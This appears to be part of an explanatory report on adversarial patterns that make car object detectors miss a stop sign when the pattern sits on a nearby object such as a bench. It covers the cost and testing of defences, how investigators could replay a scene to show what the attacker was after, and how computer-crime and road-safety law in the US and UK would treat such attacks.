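Another approach checks whether the detector's output makes sense, without altering the image. A speed limit sign in the middle of a junction, next to a stop line and a zebra crossing, suggests something has gone wrong. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, built such a check using a language model. Their program turns the detector's output into a sentence in which each word gives an object's label and rough position.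 It hides one word at a time and has the model predict it from the others. The program then scores the whole image by its least likely word.

The check's AUC is the probability that it rates a random attacked image as less consistent than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With YOLO on COCO, the AUC was 0.86 for mislabelled objects but only 0.55 for vanished ones. A vanished object is harder to catch because it leaves no label for the model to check, and a street with cars, a bench and no stop sign is perfectly normal. The check did better on vanished objects in VOC (0.74), where images contain fewer objects, so each missing one matters more.

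Yin and colleagues altered whole images, but their check uses only labels and positions, so it doesn't matter where the attacker puts the pattern. Their results should also apply to off-object attacks that change the output in the same way. The check misses swaps between objects that appear in similar scenes, such as a bus and a car. It would probably also have missed the error in Li and Shafto's experiments where SSD labelled an oven as a microwave.

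Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) got better results in *Connecting the Dots* with a check that also uses features from inside Faster R-CNN. For each class, they trained a small network to reconstruct the features that normally go with that label, including how the object relates to the rest of the scene. A poor reconstruction suggests an attack. On COCO, the AUC was 0.96 for mislabelled objects and 0.98 for hidden ones. The check can catch a hidden object because a region that the detector labels "background" may still have features that don't look like background.

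It is unclear whether this would work for the bench. In these tests, the attacker altered only the object the detector got wrong, so the check may have been responding to the altered pixels themselves. False alarms could also be a problem. The check caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but that rate is per region. If a clean image had 300 independent regions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. The true figure is probably lower because regions on the same object tend to give similar results.

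Attackers who know of such a check have defeated it, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *ADC*.

### Comparing several models

A second model may still find an object that the first one misses. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared a detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. They attacked one of the two models at a time, and the best pair recognised attacked images with an AUC of 0.999. This looks like a good way to catch a vanished object, but their score is for the whole image:

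C = 2m / (a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of objects that the two models report, and m is the number on which they agree. If the segmentation model finds eight objects and the detector finds all of them except the stop sign, C is 14/15, or 0.93. Chen and colleagues warn that even a cut-off of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images, so the cut-off would have to be lower still, and the check would miss the lost sign. The check did well in their tests because the attacks altered the whole image and caused many errors at once. An operator worried about one target should compare the models object by object and act on any stop sign that either model reports.

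The two models should also have different backbones, because if both miss the sign, there is no disagreement to flag. Noise made for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone cut the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8% to 1.5%, but cut that of a model with a Swin backbone only from 21.0% to 9.4%.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to generate a new set of slightly different detectors for every frame, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones will run. Its threat model includes patterns near the target as well as on it. Running ten detectors at once cut the speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A faster mode runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In the paper's tests, this mode was fast enough for a vehicle to stop safely at a stop sign with adversarial patches on it. But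 if a pattern on a nearby bench hides the sign from the first frame, the system never starts tracking it, so the extra detectors may never run.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't slow the detector down in use. However, *LipSSD* notes that these methods usually depend on a particular attack goal, size of change and loss, which may limit protection against attacks unlike those used in training.

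In the 2025 benchmark, for example, Zheng and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO, which alternates between improving the patches and improving the detector, on their new dataset. Average precision rose from 66.6% to 72.5% for one attack in the dataset. For two attacks that were not in it, average precision rose from 18.3% to 22.4% and from 8.2% to 37.5%, but the detector still missed most people.

More rounds of adversarial training do not seem to solve the problem. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes alternately training YOLOv10 against a patch and making a new patch against the retrained detector. Later patches worked better than earlier ones against other detectors, and the paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough.

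*ARMOR* (2026) reports better results for aerial images. Its training method masks the background and puts random patches on objects, so the patches don't need to be optimised. It worked well against attackers who knew about the defence and in physical tests. Masking the background might also help against off-object attacks by teaching the detector to rely less on an object's surroundings, as limiting context during training does. This is a guess, because the patches used in training were on the objects.

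The most relevant test is still the one by Saha and colleagues, in which adversarial training barely helped against a corner patch. Nobody seems to have trained a recent detector on images where the pattern fills one object and makes the detector miss another.

### What each defence costs and how to test it

The tests below use the operator's own images, place the adversarial pattern off the target, and assume the attacker knows about the defence. The operator should run them on the whole system, including any memory of earlier detections. The operator should also count false alarms and missed objects on clean images.

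| Defence | Main cost | Test that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | Up to 121 detector runs per image and about one point of mAP | Repeat the certification with patches as large and as close as the objects that really surround the target |
| Finding and removing patches | From under 0.1 to about 30 seconds per image, and some real objects erased | Optimise an off-object pattern against the detector and the defence together, then try harmless murals and posters |
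| Scene check | False alarms | Delete one object from the detector's output on clean images and count how often the check notices |
| Second model | Another model to run on every image | Attack both models through the same object and count how often both lose the target |
| Randomly generated detectors | A drop from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second in the continuous mode | Hide the target from the first frame onwards |
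| Adversarial training | Extra training and often some accuracy on clean images | Use an attack and a pattern position that were not in the training data |

The scene check is the easiest defence to test if it uses only labels and positions, because deleting an object from the detector's output has the same effect as a perfect vanishing attack. An operator could run this test in an afternoon without making any adversarial images.

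ObjectSeeker is the best starting point for recorded video or a fixed camera, where speed matters less and the operator can choose the lines. On a car, running it on only a sample of frames may be more realistic. Nobody seems to have tried it on the altered images that Li and Shafto published. That test would show how many of the lost targets ObjectSeeker recovers when the pattern fills a real object, and how many it misses because their confidence scores were too low.

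## Establishing what the attacker was after

When a car fails to detect a stop sign beside a patterned bench, investigators have to work out whether someone caused this deliberately. Li and Shafto write that computer-crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act do not explicitly address adversarial attacks, and that prosecutors must prove malicious intent, which intent-obfuscating attacks make harder. They conclude that there is "hardly any legal protection" against these attacks.

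Courts can infer intent from what the accused did and knew. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a US case in which the defendant, Carlson, sent thousands of emails to a single address to disrupt a website. The court found that Carlson knew about the potential damage and was motivated by it. Decorating a bench with a pattern has many more innocent explanations than flooding an address with email, so investigators would first have to show what the pattern does to the detector.

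### Replaying the scene

Investigators who have the car's footage and its detector could test the pattern as follows:

1. Run the detector on the recorded frames, with the settings the car used, and confirm that it misses the sign.
2. Digitally replace the pattern with a photograph of the bare bench, and list the detections that return.
3. Fill the same area with 199 random patterns in similar colours, then with ordinary posters, and count how often the sign disappears.
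4. Record what happens to every other object in each version.

These invented confidence scores illustrate what they might find. The car ignores any box with a confidence below 0.3.

| Object | Bare bench | Random patterns (average) | Pattern from a vanishing attack | Pattern from an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Bench | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
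| Parked car | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Cyclist | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The vanishing attack's pattern covers the bench, but it hides the sign and almost nothing else. The bench is even easier to detect with this pattern than with random ones. This is what one would expect from an algorithm that tries to remove only the sign from the list of detections, and it would be hard to explain as a side effect of art.

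If none of the 199 random patterns hides the sign, the real pattern has the strongest effect of the 200. A pattern with no special design would come first only 0.5% of the time. That does not make the maker 99.5% likely to be guilty, since investigators are looking at this bench only because a car crashed near it. If one ordinary decoration in 200 hid a nearby sign, a city with 2,000 decorated objects beside signs would have about ten that hid one by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that an object nobody has optimised, such as an elephant pasted into a photo, can disrupt detections elsewhere in the image.

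Investigators could get stronger evidence by pasting the pattern into footage of other streets. Yuan and Zhang found that patches usually work best near the view they were made for. If the pattern hides a sign only when the bench and sign are arranged as they were at the crash, someone may have designed it for that street. If it hides stop signs in many places but does not hide other objects, it was probably designed for stop signs in general.

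The attack's own mathematics suggests another test. A vanishing attack lowers the detector's loss for a list of detections that leaves out the target. For each object k in the scene, investigators can write the list that leaves out only that object, y′ₖ, and calculate:

Dₖ = average of L(W, x_random, y′ₖ) − L(W, x, y′ₖ)

L and W are the loss and weights as before, x is the image with the real pattern, and x_random is the image with a random pattern. The object with the largest Dₖ is the best guess at the target.

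Nobody seems to have tried this, but Li and Shafto's published images would make a good test because they record the true targets. An average COCO photograph has about six candidates besides the perturbed object, so guessing would find the target about 17% of the time. A much higher success rate would seriously weaken the claim that these attacks hide the target. The method could still fail when the attack disrupts a weakly detected object more than the one the attacker chose.

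### What the pattern cannot reveal

A replay can show what the pattern does, but not what its maker knew. The maker could have copied it from a website because they liked the colours. Evidence of knowledge would have to come from elsewhere, such as messages, photographs of the junction or files on the maker's computer. The files could be especially strong evidence in a vanishing attack, because the attacker has to specify which object to remove, so the code or its settings may identify the stop sign as the target.

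In a hypothetical case from Calo and colleagues, an engineer at a driverless car company tells its founder that defacing a stop sign in a certain way makes the car accelerate. The founder takes the company's own cars off the road, then defaces signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is injured. The engineer's warning and the founder's decision to suspend the fleet would be strong evidence that the founder knew about the danger, even if the markings looked harmless.

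Untargeted attacks are much harder to trace to a target. The algorithm ignores which object the attacker wants to hide, so the pattern contains no information about the target beyond what the choice of bench reveals. A replay would show damage across the scene, as in the last column of the table, which would suggest an attack but not its purpose.

Untargeted attacks hide the attacker's target better than vanishing attacks do, but their relative success rate depends on the detector. They worked much less often than vanishing attacks on YOLOv3 but more often on Faster R-CNN, so an attacker facing Faster R-CNN could gain both concealment and a better chance of success.

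### Research on reconstructing attacks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has used a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions to fund work on tracing attacks. The programme also partly funded Li and Shafto's study.

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) comes closest to addressing what the attacker wanted. Its method estimates the faint noise an attacker added to an image, which can then help locate the regions the attack targeted. Against several standard attacks, it reconstructed the pixels more accurately than ordinary noise removal and was better at recovering the model's predictions and the regions that mattered to the attack.

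If the attacker had put a sticker on the bench, investigators could photograph the bench with and without it instead of estimating the change from one altered image. But finding the sticker would only lead them to the bench. They would still need to measure how the sticker affected detection of the other objects.

Other researchers have tried to identify the attacker's method. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports that a trained model could identify both the attack algorithm and the limit on pixel changes when given the exact perturbation. The researchers also tried estimating the perturbation from the altered image alone. They did not test attacks designed to avoid identification, which a careful attacker would probably use. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) addresses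 a similar problem.

Identifying the algorithm would help rebut the claim that the pattern is only art, but it would not show what the target was. An investigator who identified TOG, for example, would not even know which of Li and Shafto's three attacks the pattern came from.

Knowing which model the attacker used might be more useful, a question that *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) investigates. If investigators could show that someone made the pattern using the same detector that the car uses, that person would find it harder to claim that the effect on the car was a coincidence. This evidence would be weaker if the detector were a popular public model, since an artist experimenting at home might use the same one.

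Investigators also need to tell deliberate changes from accidental ones. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) describes a model designed to do this for face images. In one example, two adversarial attacks made a classifier predict the wrong gender. Random noise reduced the classifier's confidence by 25% but did not change its prediction, and the model did not detect the noise. A drop in confidence alone therefore does not prove an attack, which is another reason to include random patterns in a replay.

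None of this research seems to cover object detectors or attacks that alter one object to disrupt the detection of another. A classifier usually assigns one label to the whole image, so there is no separate target object to identify. High accuracy on classifiers would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods could identify a stop sign as the target of a pattern on a bench.

### Whether tricking a car counts as hacking

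The most relevant part of the CFAA makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Courts interpret "protected computer" broadly enough to include mobile phones, so the term would probably include a driverless car. It is less clear whether a sticker transmits anything or damages the computer.

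Calo and colleagues find good arguments on both sides of whether defacing a stop sign violates the CFAA. A prosecutor could say that the sign transmits information to the car and endangers the public. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied the CFAA to someone who used a radio signal to interfere with police and emergency dispatch, and Calo and colleagues note that courts tend to read the law broadly when public safety is at risk. A defendant could reply that the car's camera only recorded what was in the street, and that nobody bypassed any security. Defacing a bench would be harder to prosecute than defacing a sign, because people have more legitimate reasons to decorate a bench.

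Judges may also worry about reading "hacking" broadly. If altering a sign to fool a car is hacking, wearing make-up to avoid recognition by airport cameras might be too. Calo and colleagues think most people would consider avoiding facial recognition a reasonable way to protect privacy.

Li and Shafto cite two later papers that differ on whether fooling a model violates the CFAA. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) says that stickers on stop signs could arguably violate it by transmitting code that damages the car. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that fooling a trained model is unlikely to violate it, because a wrong answer does not impair the system or its data.

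The second conclusion is less relevant to the bench than it looks, because it concerns a customer who submits altered images to an online service, where a mislabeled picture doesn't cause a crash. The 2020 paper lists physical destruction of a system as something that could count as damage, so a collision that wrecks the car's computer might meet the requirement.

The 2020 paper also correctly predicted that the US Supreme Court would narrowly interpret another part of the CFAA, on exceeding authorised access, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). That decision matters more to researchers who query online models than to someone who decorates a bench without logging in to any computer system.

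Even if the CFAA applies, hiding the target may help the attacker less than Li and Shafto suggest. The law requires intent to damage a computer, in this case the car's. A prosecutor who could prove the man wanted passing cars to malfunction might not have to prove he was thinking of the stop sign. The bench would still help him if he could plausibly say he never meant the pattern to affect real cars.

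These arguments are largely untested. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues wrote in 2018 that judges had rarely needed to decide how existing law applies to attacks on machine learning, and there is still no well-known prosecution for using a pattern to fool an object detector.

### Offences that do not require intent to cause harm

Li and Shafto's claim that prosecution requires proof of malicious intent is too broad. In England and Wales, section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to do any of these things intentionally, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person:

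- cause anything to be on or over a road
- interfere with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle
- interfere, directly or indirectly, with traffic equipment

The accused must interfere intentionally but does not have to want anyone to be hurt. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, write in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that the section would cover defacing a traffic sign or blocking a vehicle's sensor if this were obviously dangerous.

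The bench might be covered too. "Traffic equipment" includes anything a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near a road, and the law assumes an object is there lawfully unless someone proves otherwise. If the authority installed the bench, prosecutors could argue that putting a sticker on it was intentional interference with traffic equipment, and they would not have to prove that the man meant to interfere with the sign. If a café owned the bench, prosecutors would probably have to argue that he interfered with the car or indirectly with the sign, which would make his purpose more important.

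The harder question is whether the danger was obvious. According to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal lawyers, the test for putting something on a road is whether a reasonable bystander would see an obvious danger. Most bystanders would see none in a sticker on a bench. But the Act also requires courts to consider any circumstances the accused is shown to have known about. A reasonable person who knew that the sticker made cars miss stop signs would think it dangerous. The case would therefore depend on what the man knew about the pattern's effect, which prosecutors could prove without showing he wanted a crash.

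Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the interference caused an accident, as the court confirmed in *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, a case about a sign left on a road. The man could in principle be guilty even if every car stopped correctly. The replay would still be useful evidence that the pattern was dangerous.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a more serious offence, section 22B. It applies when someone breaks section 22A and causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures another person. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove causation, so a replay could be central to the case. The offence was still not in force in May 2026, and it won't cover cars without authorised self-driving features.

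The same Act changes the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle. That offence applies poorly to the bench, because it concerns getting onto a vehicle or tampering with part of it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended clarifying that it covers sensors and software, but a sticker across the street doesn't touch either of them.

Scotland has a broader offence, culpable and reckless conduct, which can apply to people who endanger the public in the face of obvious dangers or with utter disregard for the consequences. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to injure. A court convicted a farmer who set fire to a field for a legitimate reason and failed to act when smoke blew across a road and contributed to a crash. Someone who knew that a pattern made cars miss signs, but put it up as art anyway, could be in a similar position.

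Many US states also have offences of reckless endangerment, which Li and Shafto do not discuss. These generally require proof that someone consciously ignored a serious risk. A prosecutor who could not prove that the man wanted to cause a crash might still prove that he knew about the risk and ignored it.

Prosecutors may also have a minor charge that has nothing to do with the detector. English courts have treated painting a pavement with water-soluble paint as criminal damage, so putting a hard-to-remove sticker on someone else's bench might qualify too. The penalty would probably be much smaller than the penalty for causing a fatal crash.

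Hiding the target protects an attacker from prosecution more when the failure endangers nobody. Suppose a pattern on a shelf stops a warehouse camera from detecting a thief. Road-safety laws would not apply, and prosecutors would probably have to show that the person who put the pattern there meant to help with the theft. They could use a replay to show that the pattern hides people, but they would need other evidence to connect its maker to the thief.

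### Responsibilities of the system's provider

If the attacker successfully blames the detector, attention turns to the company that supplied it. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that courts had no industry standard for deciding whether a developer had been negligent about adversarial examples. Responsibility may also be unclear when a product combines open-source models, commercial software and cloud services.

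Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Whether a camera system counts as high-risk depends on its use, and most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle-approval law. The Act does not specify where in the scene a test pattern should go, so a provider that tests only patterns on the target could overlook the risk from nearby objects.

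Investigators need good records whoever is at fault. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues urged developers to build systems that raise alerts during attacks and keep suitable logs. The EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For a replay, the most useful records are the original frames, the exact version of the detector, its thresholds and the scores of boxes it discarded. Heavily compressed video may lose part of the pattern, and investigators cannot tell from the final detections alone how close the detector came to finding the sign. A system that generates random detectors for each frame, such as the one from Wu and colleagues, must also store its random numbers so that investigators can recreate those detectors.

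What investigators can conclude also depends on their access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a process for investigating AI failures in which confidence in the findings falls as access becomes more limited. Under this process, even evidence from inside the model may indicate the cause but does not automatically prove it, and investigators must consider whether the system failed without an attack. For the bench, they would check whether the detector also misses the sign when the pattern is gone, perhaps because of glare or a branch in front of the sign.

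Britain's Automated Vehicles Act may make this access easier to get, because it provides for official inspectors who can investigate incidents and makes it an offence to obstruct them. Elsewhere, an operator buying a detection system could ask for a contract that guarantees access to the model and its logs after an incident. Without that access, investigators might have to test a newer version of the detector that no longer makes the same mistake.
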